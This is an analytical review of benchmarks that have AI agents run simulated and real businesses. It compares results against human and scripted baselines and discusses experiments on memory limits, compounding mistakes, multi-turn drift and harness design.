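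*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) places the agent's shop in a market with 60 other sellers, all of which follow fixed programs. The agent buys goods from suppliers and sells them to businesses in several countries, so it has to deal with tariffs, permits and buyers' questions. Its score is its net worth, with unsold stock counted at 85% of cost.

| Test | Simulated time | Starting money | Runs | Best model | Best comparison score |
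|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YC-Bench | 1 year | $200,000 | 36 (12 models) | $1.27 million on average (Claude Opus 4.6) | – |
| CEO-Bench | 500 days | $1 million | 48 (16 models) | $12.6 million in its best run (Claude Fable 5) | $15.8 million (fixed program) |
| MerchantBench | 365 days | 3,000 yuan | 48 (8 models, 2 harnesses) | 59,460 yuan on average (Qwen3.7-Max) | 217,610 yuan (average of three people) |
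| Business Arena | 30 days | $80,000 | 150 (15 models) | $188,488 on average (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | $436,195 (expert-designed program) |

MerchantBench and Business Arena come from teams at Alibaba, which also develops the Qwen models. Qwen3.7-Max came first in MerchantBench but twelfth in Business Arena.

### Notes about clients who cheat

Only four of the twelve models in YC-Bench stayed solvent in all three runs, and 14 of the 36 runs ended in bankruptcy. Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 each averaged more than $1 million. Two other models made a profit on average, and the remaining seven finished below the $200,000 they started with.

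He and colleagues call scratchpad use the strongest predictor of success. The three leaders wrote in it between 2.7 and 10.6 times per 100 turns, and eight of the other nine models wrote less than once. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which took more notes than GLM-5 but went bankrupt in two of its three runs. Across all twelve models, the rank correlation between note-taking and final funds is about 0.66, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Without the three leaders it falls to about 0.33. Note-taking therefore separates the best models from the rest but is only weakly related to the order of the others. Better models may also take more notes without the notes being the reason they do better.

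The content of the agents' notes probably mattered more than how often they wrote them. Opus 4.6 had usually listed the cheating clients by about its 25th turn. In two-thirds of all runs, the agent wrote nothing in its notes about avoiding any of them. Half of the models accepted cheating clients' contracts more often than if they had chosen at random. Failing to identify these clients caused 47% of bankruptcies, more than any other cause.

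Limited memory does not fully explain this, because an agent with an empty scratchpad could still have found out which clients to avoid. It would forget a failed contract after 20 turns, and He et al. describe the scratchpad as the only way to keep information for longer. But the agent also has a command that lists its past successes and failures with each client, and its instructions tell it to check that list for patterns. The top models did not need to wait for a failure, because they noticed that the amount of work had jumped as soon as they accepted the contract.

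Some agents wrote good notes but didn't follow them. On its seventh turn in one run, Sonnet 4.6 wrote down a correct formula for checking whether it could meet a deadline, and a rule to do one task at a time. On the next turn it accepted four contracts without inspecting them, and it averaged about seven at once over the run. Employees who split their time between contracts work more slowly on each, so many of the deadlines became impossible to meet. The agent could see the rule on every turn. However, the benchmark's instructions include running several tasks at once when possible, so Sonnet may have been following them instead of its own better rule.

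Gemini 3 Flash did fairly well with almost no notes. It repeated the same four commands every turn: accept a contract, assign all eight employees, start work and move the clock forward. This closely resembles He and colleagues' baseline program, which always takes the best-paid contract and puts everyone on it. Flash accepted 12 contracts from cheating clients and failed every one, yet it averaged $394,000 and never went bankrupt. An agent had to avoid cheating clients to make a very large profit, but it could survive without learning anything about its clients as long as it kept its staff on one job at a time.

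### Fortunes and bankruptcies from the same model

Chen and colleagues ran each model three times and ranked the models by their best run. The Decoder's headline, *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, is true only of these best runs. All three of those models also went bankrupt at least once.

| Model | Final cash in best run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 (day 385) |
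| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 (both around day 190) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 (day 134) |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | none |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,000 | none |
| Kimi K2.6 | $44,000 | none |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 |

If a bankrupt run counts as zero, GPT-5.6 Sol's average is about $3.8 million, a third of its published score. Across all 16 models, 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. The three models that stayed solvent for 500 days in every run still lost at least 63% of their money.

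Every run used the same random seed, which makes chance events in the simulated market more alike across runs, so the spread in results probably owes more to the agents' own choices than it would if the seed varied. Early choices matter a great deal because the company has to spend money long before it earns any. In Fable 5's best run, cash fell from $1 million to about $626,000 by day 30 before growing to $12.6 million. An agent that panicked at that point would have missed the profit. Claude Opus 4.7 was too cautious. It repeatedly cut its spending and waited, and finished its best run with $71,000. GPT-5.5 had the opposite problem in its best run, reaching $6.6 million partway through and then losing almost all of it.

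Three runs are too few to rank models whose results vary this much. Pan and colleagues ran each model ten times in Business Arena and estimated the reliability of the scores, where 1 means that the scores reflect only lasting differences between models. Reliability was 0.63 for a single run and 0.94 for an average of ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average but lost money in one of its ten runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 did not lose money in any run.

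The harness also affects the results. Fable 5 did worse on CEO-Bench in Anthropic's Claude Code than in the researchers' minimal harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in OpenAI's Codex. In both cases, the agent took far fewer turns per simulated day. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is that these harnesses' instructions are written for software engineering.

### Comparisons with people and fixed programs

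MerchantBench has a firmer human baseline than the first Vending-Bench, which had only one human player. Three people each ran the shop through a dashboard for the full 365 simulated days, over five calendar days. None had run an online shop before. They finished with an average of 217,610 yuan. The best combination of model and harness, Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes, averaged 59,460 yuan, or 27.3% of the human average.

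Three people are a small sample, and a dashboard may be easier to understand than the text that agents receive. The sales data run from June 2025 to May 2026, so the participants may also have remembered some of that year's fashions. But experienced merchants would presumably have earned more than these beginners, and the gap is probably too large for the dashboard and remembered fashions to explain all of it.

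The people earned more mainly because they sold more. They handled 9,442 orders on average, while no combination of model and harness averaged more than 3,398. Their profit margin of 35% was lower than most of the agents'. As their cash grew, they moved to more expensive goods, but went back to cheap, popular ones when the expensive goods sold badly. They also adapted to the seasons, and their profits peaked in winter. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.6 sold goods in much the same price range all year, even when they could afford better goods.

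Shi and colleagues also ran a simple program that removes products after a week without sales, or when there is a problem with the supplier, and replaces them using the daily market report. It averaged 24,480 yuan, and ten of the 16 combinations of model and harness beat it. Qwen3.7-Max's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol at the top of the ranking could easily be luck. Both ran in the Hermes harness, where GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 52,930 yuan and the standard deviation of Qwen3.7-Max's three runs was 55% of their average.

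In CEO-Bench, no model beat the fixed program. It sets its prices once, spends a fixed amount each day on advertising to one group of customers and improving the product for them, and adjusts its computing capacity to demand. But the program had two large advantages. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions on the same random seed that the agents faced and kept the best. The program also uses the simulator's own table of which advertising channel works best for each group, which the agents have to work out from their sales. Its $15.8 million shows that a simple, steady plan could make a lot of money in this market, but much of what the benchmark tests is whether agents can find such a plan.

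The expert-designed programs in Business Arena are a fairer comparison in one respect, because they use only information that the agents can also get. The best program gained about $356,000, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gained about $108,000 on average, or 30% as much. The program bought 52 different products and kept reinvesting the proceeds, whereas the leading models bought only seven or eight products. However, it was the best of several programs written by people who knew how the simulation worked, and Gemini's average beat four of the six that Pan and colleagues describe in detail.

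### Similar balances from different businesses

Pan and colleagues use these programs to estimate how much money an agent could have made, and separately measure how it bought, priced and sold its goods. The separate measurements show that Qwen 3.7 Max and MiniMax M3 had different weaknesses, although they finished with similar averages of $47,956 and $43,064. Qwen never had more than 22% of its starting money invested and needed to look for more opportunities. MiniMax invested 61% but sold only 30% of its stock, so it needed to choose better opportunities. Both also paid more than $20,000 in fines for trading without permits.

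Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 finished with final balances within $900 of each other. Opus 4.8 turned 84% of buyers' questions into sales, the highest rate of all 15 models, compared with 61% for Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.6 sold 95% of its stock, compared with 72% for Opus 4.8. The final balance would therefore not help an employer choose between them for answering customers or clearing a warehouse.

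Business Arena also links each gain or loss to the decisions behind it. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash worked out the full cost of delivering a product to Brazil, priced it accordingly and made a 31.5% margin. In the same run, it underestimated the delivery costs of another product and made a loss equal to 37% of the sale price.

Such links show where the money went, but not what the agent would have earned with different decisions. Pan and colleagues test some alternatives by comparing programs that differ in one respect. A program that chose products by demand finished about $64,000 ahead of one that mainly chose the cheapest products. Programs that priced goods sensibly also beat those that charged extreme prices or sold near cost, so the simulation seems to reward ordinary commercial sense.

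### Losing the thread and judging badly

An agent loses the thread when it loses long-term coherence, and it judges badly when it keeps working with the right facts but makes poor choices. Shi and colleagues make a related distinction between operational coherence, which means continuing to run the shop, and strategic coherence, which means continuing to make decisions that serve the goal and fit the evidence. They count a bad strategy that an agent never revises as incoherence, although an agent can follow one without forgetting anything.

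In some MerchantBench runs, agents neglected useful work after misjudging their situation. In one run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that the shop could not recover, although it still had useful things to do. It then took no action in the shop at 355 of its remaining 523 opportunities. In another, Qwen3.7-Max wrongly concluded on day 282 that the year would end on day 285. It stopped filling empty places in the shop with 83 days left, and realised its mistake only after day 285 had passed.

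Even in these cases, it is hard to blame lost information alone, because the agents had access to the correct information but relied on an old or mistaken note. Qwen's instructions included the shop's starting date and the length of its run, 365 days. Similarly, in YC-Bench, Sonnet 4.6's notes still listed a balance of $152,000 when it was $3,000 in debt, although the harness showed it the correct balance at the start of every turn.

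In one MerchantBench run, Claude Opus 4.8 stayed on task but showed bad judgement. It followed a consistent plan for months, removing weaker products in the belief that this would send more customers to the rest, and cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. But demand for each product was independent, and the instructions included a warning that empty places would reduce the products' exposure.

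Many of the mistakes in YC-Bench were also poor decisions made with full information. The agent can look up how much work a contract needs and how fast each employee does that kind of work. He and colleagues break down the failures of 11 models, and for seven of them a substantial share of failures came from assigning employees who could not finish in time. For Sonnet 4.6, 59% of failed contracts came from assigning too few people or the wrong ones, and only 12% from returning to a client that had already cheated it.

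Staying active was not enough to do well either. Shi and colleagues measured how often each agent used a shop tool during its least active 30 days. GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct used one at 99.4% of its opportunities, compared with 100% for the people, and made 87% as many tool calls as they did over the year. Yet it finished with only 19% of their money. Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes fell to 22% in its least active period but earned about 45% more than Sol did in ReAct. Across all the combinations, more active agents tended to earn more, so inactivity probably cost some of them money. But Sol was so active that most of the gap between it and the people must come from its decisions, such as settling for few sales at high margins.

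Some agents identified a problem but did not act on it, so better notes would not have prevented these failures. In YC-Bench, Grok 4.20 noted that it was running out of money, then accepted a contract from a client with whom it had never succeeded. In Business Arena, DeepSeek V4 Pro received a warning about trading without a permit and recognised that it needed to fix the problem, but it never applied for one. It went on to commit 34 violations in that run and paid $80,000 in fines, equal to its starting capital.

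### How much delayed feedback explains

Even an attentive agent with good judgement can go wrong if it learns the results of a decision too late. This explanation is strongest for CEO-Bench, where product development and advertising can take weeks to pay off. During those weeks, the agent sees its cash fall whether the investment was good or bad.

But the weaker models were already making poor decisions in the first weeks. Chen and colleagues asked the agents to forecast their cash four weeks ahead. In the first four simulated weeks, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 made much larger errors than Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Those three models also put less than 20% of their advertising money into the best channel for each group, which is worse than choosing at random. They could have learned which channels worked from their own sales records.

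Chen and colleagues also shortened the simulation to 50 days and told the agents about the change. No model finished with more than its starting $1 million, and the researchers conclude that models are weak at coordinating decisions even towards a short-term goal. The result makes long-term forgetting a less likely explanation, but it does not rule out delayed returns, because 50 days may be too short for most investments to pay off.

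Delay seems less important in the other start-up and in the online shop. In YC-Bench, an agent can detect a cheating client as soon as it compares the amount of work before and after accepting it. In MerchantBench, some agents handled late problems badly. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro left products unchanged after customers had returned them for refunds. But about 12.5% of the people's orders also went wrong, through cancellations, late deliveries, refunds and similar problems, compared with 9% to 19% of the agents' orders. The people therefore did not earn more by avoiding more of these problems.

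Pan and colleagues tried to measure the effect of delay in Business Arena. They saved copies of a business run by Qwen 3.8 Max, continued each copy in three ways and kept the two most promising results, repeating this until day 30. The final net worth was $108,878 when they chose every five days. Choosing every day produced $93,111, about the same as the best of six ordinary runs. They take this as evidence that the business that looks best after one day is often not the best in the long run. That is plausible, but the difference of about $16,000 could well be chance, since ordinary runs of this model have a standard deviation of about $51,000. Running the same business several times each with quick and slow feedback would be a more direct test.

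## Experiments on memory, context length and recovery from mistakes

The record of a failed run shows what the agent did, but often not why. If an agent orders the same drinks twice, it may have forgotten the first order, or it may never have understood that the order went through. Experiments that change one thing at a time, such as how much history the agent can see, are better evidence of the cause. Only a few exist, and most used models from 2024 and 2025. They give little support to the idea that agents collapsed because their memory was full. There is better evidence that an agent's own earlier mistakes and guesses mislead it, and that a harness can help by checking the agent's work.

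### How often an agent must recover

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the job, it will finish a 27-step office task about 76% of the time (0.99 to the power of 27). It has about a two in a billion chance of getting through the 2,000 messages of a Vending-Bench run.

An agent that does get through 2,000 messages must therefore make far fewer mistakes than this, or recover from nearly all of them. At one mistake per hundred steps, it will make about 20 in a run. To finish half of its runs, it can afford a fatal mistake on only about one step in 2,900:

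fatal mistakes per step = 1 − 0.5^(1/2,000) ≈ 0.035%

That is about 3.5% of its mistakes, so it has to recover from the other 96.5%. If it recovered from 90%, it would finish about 13% of its runs, and if it recovered from 99%, it would finish about 82%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a general formula for an agent that never recovers. If it gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with an overall success rate of s is:

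number of steps = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing one of about 690 steps. This gain of less than one percentage point would barely show up on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent handle tasks ten times as long.

These calculations assume that every step is equally risky and that a mistake on one step does not affect the next, but real work is less uniform. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 24% of the tasks in TheAgentCompany, taking 29 steps on average. If all steps were equally risky and any mistake made the task fail, it would have got about 95% of its steps right. At that rate, it would have had less than one chance in 10,000 of getting through even 200 messages of Vending-Bench, yet it made a profit in three of its five runs. The steps in running a vending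 machine are evidently easier, or the mistakes easier to undo, so a single failure rate cannot describe an agent on every kind of work.

### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) tested a similar assumption on the software tasks that METR had timed people doing. The agents' results fit well with a constant risk of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task. Each agent would then have a half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Ord took the good fit as a hint that longer tasks contain more sub-tasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task.

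Some of METR's own figures do not quite fit, however. With a constant risk, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time would be about three times shorter than those it completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that they were four to six times shorter. Later analyses used a Weibull curve, which allows the risk to change as a task goes on:

success rate = exp(−(t ÷ s)^κ)

Here t is the length of the task and s sets the time scale. If κ (kappa) is 1, the risk of failure is constant, and if κ is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), one analysis put κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and at about 0.37 for people. With a κ of 0.7, an agent would complete about 3% of tasks ten times as long as its 50% time horizon, compared with 0.1% if the risk were constant. Ord has since accepted, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline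 as a Task Goes On*, that the risk is probably not constant.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that differences between tasks can make an agent's risk of failure seem to fall as a task goes on, even if the risk never changes within any task. Suppose an agent has a constant 5% risk of failure per minute on half of its tasks and a constant 0.5% risk on the other half. On very short tasks, its average risk is close to 2.75% a minute. On two-hour tasks, it fails almost all of the riskier kind, so nearly all its successes come from the safer kind, and its success rate falls by only about 0.5% with each extra minute. Running the same tasks repeatedly could show whether the apparent decline comes from such differences or from the agent becoming safer once it has survived the start of a task.

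*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested agents on artificial tasks of varying length, in 10,664 runs. It compared how well a constant risk of failure per step, a sudden threshold and a straight-line decline fit the results. The constant risk fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then failed abruptly. The study did not test a gradually falling risk, so it does not contradict the Weibull results.

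The 96.5% is therefore only a rough guide. If most of the risk comes from a few difficult moments, such as the first delivery in Vending-Bench, how well an agent recovers at those moments matters much more than its average.

### More history did not help

Backlund and Petersson tested the effect of memory by letting GPT-4o mini see its latest 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of history. They ran each version five times and kept everything else the same. The agents with more history did worse, which suggests that forgetting was not the reason they failed.

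The agents also used their note-taking tools about equally often in all three versions, so those with the shortest history did not make up for it by taking more notes. Backlund and Petersson suggest that language models are worse at picking out the important facts from a longer text.

The result is weak evidence because GPT-4o mini's performance varied so much between runs. With 30,000 tokens, only two of its five runs made a profit, so a couple of unlucky runs could have changed the ranking of the three versions. A small model from 2024 may also handle a long history worse than current models do.

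Claude 3.5 Sonnet's notes are another reason to doubt that forgetting was the main problem. It wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day, recording sales, stock and whether the day had been good or bad, but never read the summaries back. It still earned more than any other model. Backlund and Petersson think writing the summaries may have helped it reason. Recent summaries also stayed in its visible history for a while, so Sonnet could use them without looking them up.

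### Did agents stop selling because their memory was full?

Backlund and Petersson also compared the average day each model stopped selling with the average day its history reached the 30,000-token limit.

| Model | Day sales stopped | Day history was full |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 |
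| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Backlund and Petersson conclude in their abstract that memory limits do not cause the breakdowns.

However, the low correlation depends on Gemini 2.0 Pro, and without that model it rises to about 0.81. It is reasonable to treat the model separately because its figures probably come from a single run instead of five. Its average net worth is identical to its lowest, as are its average and lowest sales.

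A correlation of 0.81 does not show that a full memory made agents stop selling, either, because some agents used many more messages per simulated day than others. Suppose the history fills up after 400 messages. An agent that uses 10 messages a day will fill it on day 40, and its 2,000 messages will last 200 days. An agent that uses 40 a day will fill it on day 10 and run for 50 days. If both stop selling halfway through their runs, they stop on days 100 and 25. The slower agent fills its memory later and stops selling later, even though memory caused neither failure.

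The published figures fit this explanation. Backlund and Petersson also report how far through its run each model was when it stopped selling, which gives a rough estimate of how many days its runs lasted. Across all nine models, the correlation between this estimated run length and the day the history filled up is about 0.89. The pace of the agents can therefore explain a high correlation, and also a low one if an agent that uses few messages a day fails early for some other reason, as Gemini 2.0 Pro seems to have done.

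Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their history was full, often long after. As Backlund and Petersson argue, this is evidence against the growing amount of text being the problem, since the text had stopped growing by then. But the timing is compatible with forgetting, because an agent starts to lose its old messages only when the history is full.

A better test would look at individual runs, measure time in messages instead of days, and check whether the agent's mistake involved a fact that had left its context window. In the runs that failed on their first order, the agent misread an expected delivery date. Forgetting cannot explain those failures, because the e-mail was usually still in the context window.

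### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A mistake may also make the next one more likely, which would make a long run even riskier than the simple arithmetic suggests. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one of the words, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

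All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first addition. But when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual additions also fell as the task went on, even though Sinha and colleagues gave a model credit for adding the right number to a wrong total.

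To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with answers of their own, varied how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The history was always the same length, so only the mistakes could explain a difference between the versions. Many models did worse than on their first turn even when the history had no mistakes, which is an effect of length. Their accuracy fell further when the history contained more mistakes.

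Larger models coped better with long histories, but not with mistakes in them. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no mistakes, but still got worse as Sinha and colleagues added mistakes to it. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, which after many mistakes is to make another.

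Sinha and colleagues tried several remedies. Telling models to check their previous total helped some of them at first, but the checks used up the context window sooner and sometimes introduced new mistakes. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better. This is easy in an addition task, because the model needs only the latest total. An agent running a shop could lose track of an order if its old messages were removed. Still, a shorter history contains fewer of the agent's mistakes, which might be why GPT-4o mini did better with one in Vending-Bench.

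The most effective remedy was to use models trained to reason at length before answering. Qwen3 models in their thinking mode were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Reasoning also let models do much more in one turn. None of the large models tested could reliably add more than six numbers at once without reasoning, while GPT-5 with reasoning could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 came next with 432.

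Reasoning models can still get stuck repeating themselves. In its worst Vending-Bench run, the reasoning model o3-mini wrote almost the same useless sentence for about 1,300 messages. Adding numbers is also much simpler than running a business, where an agent often has to take its earlier decisions into account.

### Guesses made before all the facts arrive

Laban, Hayashi and their colleagues (2025) examined a different kind of early mistake in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took 600 instructions from existing tests, such as coding and maths problems, and split each into pieces. In one problem, the user first asks only how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight. Later messages give the number of snowballs he wants, how fast he makes them and how fast they melt.

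They tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. On average, models scored 39% lower when they received the pieces one at a time than when they received the original instruction. They scored almost the same as with the original when a single message listed all the pieces, so splitting the instruction had not removed much information. The models often guessed the missing details, answered too soon and then relied on their wrong answer when new facts arrived.

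Laban and Hayashi ran every conversation ten times to compare good and bad attempts. A model's score on its better attempts (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between that score and its score on worse attempts (the 10th percentile) more than doubled. The models could usually still solve the problem, but much less consistently. Agents in business simulations vary similarly from run to run, and wrong guesses early in a run could be one reason.

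The researchers then tried repeating the user's information to two of the models, on four of the six types of task.

| How the model received the information | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All pieces listed in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece at a time | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One piece at a time, with earlier pieces repeated each turn | 61.8% | 65.3% |
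| One piece at a time, with a full list at the end | 66.5% | 76.6% |

In both the second and last rows, the final message contains everything the model needs. But the models scored 14 to 18 points lower if they had already been through the conversation, so missing information cannot be the whole problem. Their earlier answers probably misled them, since these conversations were too short for length to matter much. Laban and Hayashi could have tested this more directly by replacing the wrong answers with correct ones.

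Reasoning did not help here, as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the other models. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. A model that works out each addition afresh can ignore an earlier wrong total, but it may treat an assumption it made three messages ago as the user's. That could explain why reasoning solved the problem in one experiment and not in the other.

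### Newer models and training

Training can fix much of this problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that teaches models to wait for the facts before answering, and then to answer as they would if they had received everything at once. Llama 3.1 8B's score on split instructions rose from 44.7% to 71.7%, and four other models also improved. Because the method changes both the early replies and the final answer, the gain does not measure the harm done by early guesses alone.

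Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) offers a rival explanation. If models misunderstand what the user wants, remembering the user's words better would not be enough.

Some leading models from the first half of 2026 still had trouble with outdated information in their own replies. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) tested models on long conversations in which facts change. After a user had revised a price several times, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an old price from its earlier replies. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were more reliable, and scores on this part of the test ranged from 19.6% to 90.0%. An agent that buys from several suppliers also has to track changing prices.

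These studies do not repeat the experiment with planted mistakes on current models. The Qwen3 results suggest that such models would do well at the addition task, but they are weaker evidence about whether a wrong belief in week one of a business simulation would still affect an agent in week ten.

### One model in two harnesses

The harness can cause or prevent some of these problems because it determines how much the agent sees of its earlier work. In TheAgentCompany, GPT-4o completed 8.6% of the tasks with the OpenHands harness, which uses a single agent, but only 4.0% with the OWL RolePlay harness, which divides the work between several.

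Xu and colleagues think that OWL loses track of its progress. Its main agent delegates web browsing to a specialist agent, which often reaches its step limit before it finishes. The main agent then revises the plan and sends the specialist back, but it often cannot find where it left off. Many websites show a new page without changing the web address, so the specialist cannot return to that page using the address alone.

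Other differences between the two agents could explain part of the result. Xu and colleagues describe both as using GPT-4o, but the OWL agent also used o3-mini. The harnesses also read web pages differently. OWL looks at images of the pages, so it had less trouble closing ownCloud's pop-up, but it clicked on the wrong things more often. The agents completed only 15 and seven tasks, so some of the difference could also be luck. The explanation about lost progress comes from reading the runs, and Xu and colleagues did not test it by giving OWL a higher step limit or a better handover.

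### An agent that keeps lessons

In *Learning on the Job* (October 2025), Yang, Yang and colleagues built MUSE, a harness that checks its work and stores lessons for later tasks. They reported that it fully completed 41.1% of the tasks in TheAgentCompany and earned a partial score of 51.8%. The best earlier partial score in their comparison was 43.2%, from Claude Sonnet 4 in a version of OpenHands. MUSE used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

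MUSE first divides a task into sub-tasks. One agent attempts a sub-task, using up to 20 actions, and a second agent then reviews the attempt. The reviewer checks that the first agent's conclusions match what that agent saw, that the required files exist and that no data has gone missing. It can open the websites and files itself, so it does not have to rely on the first agent's account.

If the sub-task succeeded, the reviewer turns the successful steps into a written procedure. If it failed, the reviewer explains why, and the first agent can try again without following the stored procedures, in case they were the problem. After a second failure, the first agent makes a new plan. After the whole task, MUSE also stores more general advice and tips for using each tool.

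To avoid filling the context window, MUSE shows the agent only an index of its procedures, and the agent opens individual procedures as needed. The procedures for ownCloud include going to a folder by its web address instead of clicking through links, and pressing Escape to close the kind of pop-up that had stopped many of Xu and colleagues' agents.

*Towards Self-Evolving Agents* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, measured what each part of MUSE contributes. The experiments used 18 tasks from TheAgentCompany and the same model throughout.

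| Version of MUSE | Partial score | Checkpoints passed (of 85) | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and acting only | 43.2% | 54 | 10 minutes |
| With the reviewer | 55.9% | 56.2 | 15 minutes |
| With the reviewer and stored lessons | 64.6% | 62.2 | 17 minutes |

The reviewer raised the partial score by almost 13 points, but MUSE passed only about two more checkpoints. Half of the partial score depends on finishing the task, so the reviewer must have helped mainly by turning nearly finished tasks into finished ones. This is good evidence that agents were failing some tasks they could have completed if something had caught their mistakes. The size of the gain is uncertain because the version without a reviewer seems to have been run only once. It passed a whole number of checkpoints, while the other two figures look like averages.

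Stored lessons added another nine points on these tasks. MUSE had already practised the same tasks, so the gain shows that it can get better at a job it repeats, but not that the lessons help with new work. The lessons are ordinary text, so other models can use them too. DeepSeek-V3's partial score on the 18 tasks rose from 28.0% to 36.8% when it had access to stored lessons.

### Did MUSE practise on the test?

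MUSE learned from some of the tasks it was later scored on. Yang and colleagues had it practise the 18 tasks three times, froze its memory and ran it on all 175 tasks, including those 18. Their list of results shows that it completed 13 of the 18 practised tasks (72%) and 59 of the other 157 (38%). Excluding the practised tasks lowers its partial score from 51.8% to about 48.7% and its full completion rate from 41.1% to 37.6%.

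Practice explains little of MUSE's lead, because other agents also scored higher on the 18 tasks it had practised than on the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro in OpenHands had a partial score of 57.7% on those tasks and 39.3% on the whole benchmark, which implies about 37% on the other 157. MUSE led by about 11.5 points on the tasks it had not practised, compared with 12.5 points overall. GPT-4o played the colleagues in MUSE's runs, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet played them in the original tests, which may account for a little of MUSE's lead.

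It is less clear that the stored lessons helped with new tasks. Yang and colleagues did not run MUSE without them on the whole benchmark, but they did on 12 hard tasks that it had not practised. The partial score was 23.7% without the lessons and 33.4% with them. However, in the full run, MUSE averaged only about 26% on the same 12 tasks, even though it had lessons from the same kind of practice. Most of the apparent gain on new tasks could therefore be luck.

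MUSE's lead on the hard tasks should also be treated with caution, because Yang and colleagues chose tasks on which most agents had scored close to zero, which guaranteed a low score for the older agents. Even without lessons, MUSE scored far more on these tasks than the 3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro in OpenHands. The full benchmark is a fairer comparison, and the design of the harness still seems to have made a substantial difference there.

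### Explanations that rest on transcripts

Researchers have experimented with changing the length of the history, the mistakes in it, the timing of instructions and the design of the harness, and each change affected the results. They have not run such an experiment on the misread delivery dates in the first Vending-Bench. The only evidence there comes from transcripts, though these show fairly clearly what the agent believed.

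The evidence that self-conditioning affects agents in more realistic work also comes from transcripts. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three other benchmarks, looking for agents that repeated their earlier mistakes. They estimate that this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. Unlike the addition experiment, in which the models clearly knew how to add, the transcripts can't rule out that agents repeated mistakes simply because they had no better idea.

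Transcripts also suggest that agents have become better at recovery. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model from 2023 and 32 by a newer model. The older model tended to repeat an action that had failed, while the newer one was much more likely to adapt. Agents still struggled when they received no clear feedback or had to look for information on their own. Because the researchers studied failed runs, they would have missed many mistakes that an agent recovered from before finishing the task. They therefore cannot tell from this sample how close either model came to the 96.5% recovery rate that a 2,000-step run might require.

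## Agents running real businesses

In a simulated business, a program or a language model plays every customer and supplier. Since 2025, Anthropic, Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs have also put agents in charge of real businesses, where customers can argue, play tricks or stay away. Only Anthropic's office shops came close to steady profits, and that took many changes and a lot of human help.

| Business | How long it ran | What people did | Result |
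|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office shop, first phase | About a month in 2025 | Restocked it and played the wholesalers | Lost money |
| Anthropic's office shops, second phase | Several months in 2025 | Approved purchases, restocked, dealt with trouble | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
| Café in Stockholm | Since April 2026 | Made and served the food and drinks | Down 94% by June, still unprofitable in November |
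| Shop in San Francisco | Since April 2026 | Worked in the shop | Losing money in September |
| 15 online businesses (MMM-Bench) | 77 hours in 2026 | Very little | All lost between $18 and $503 |
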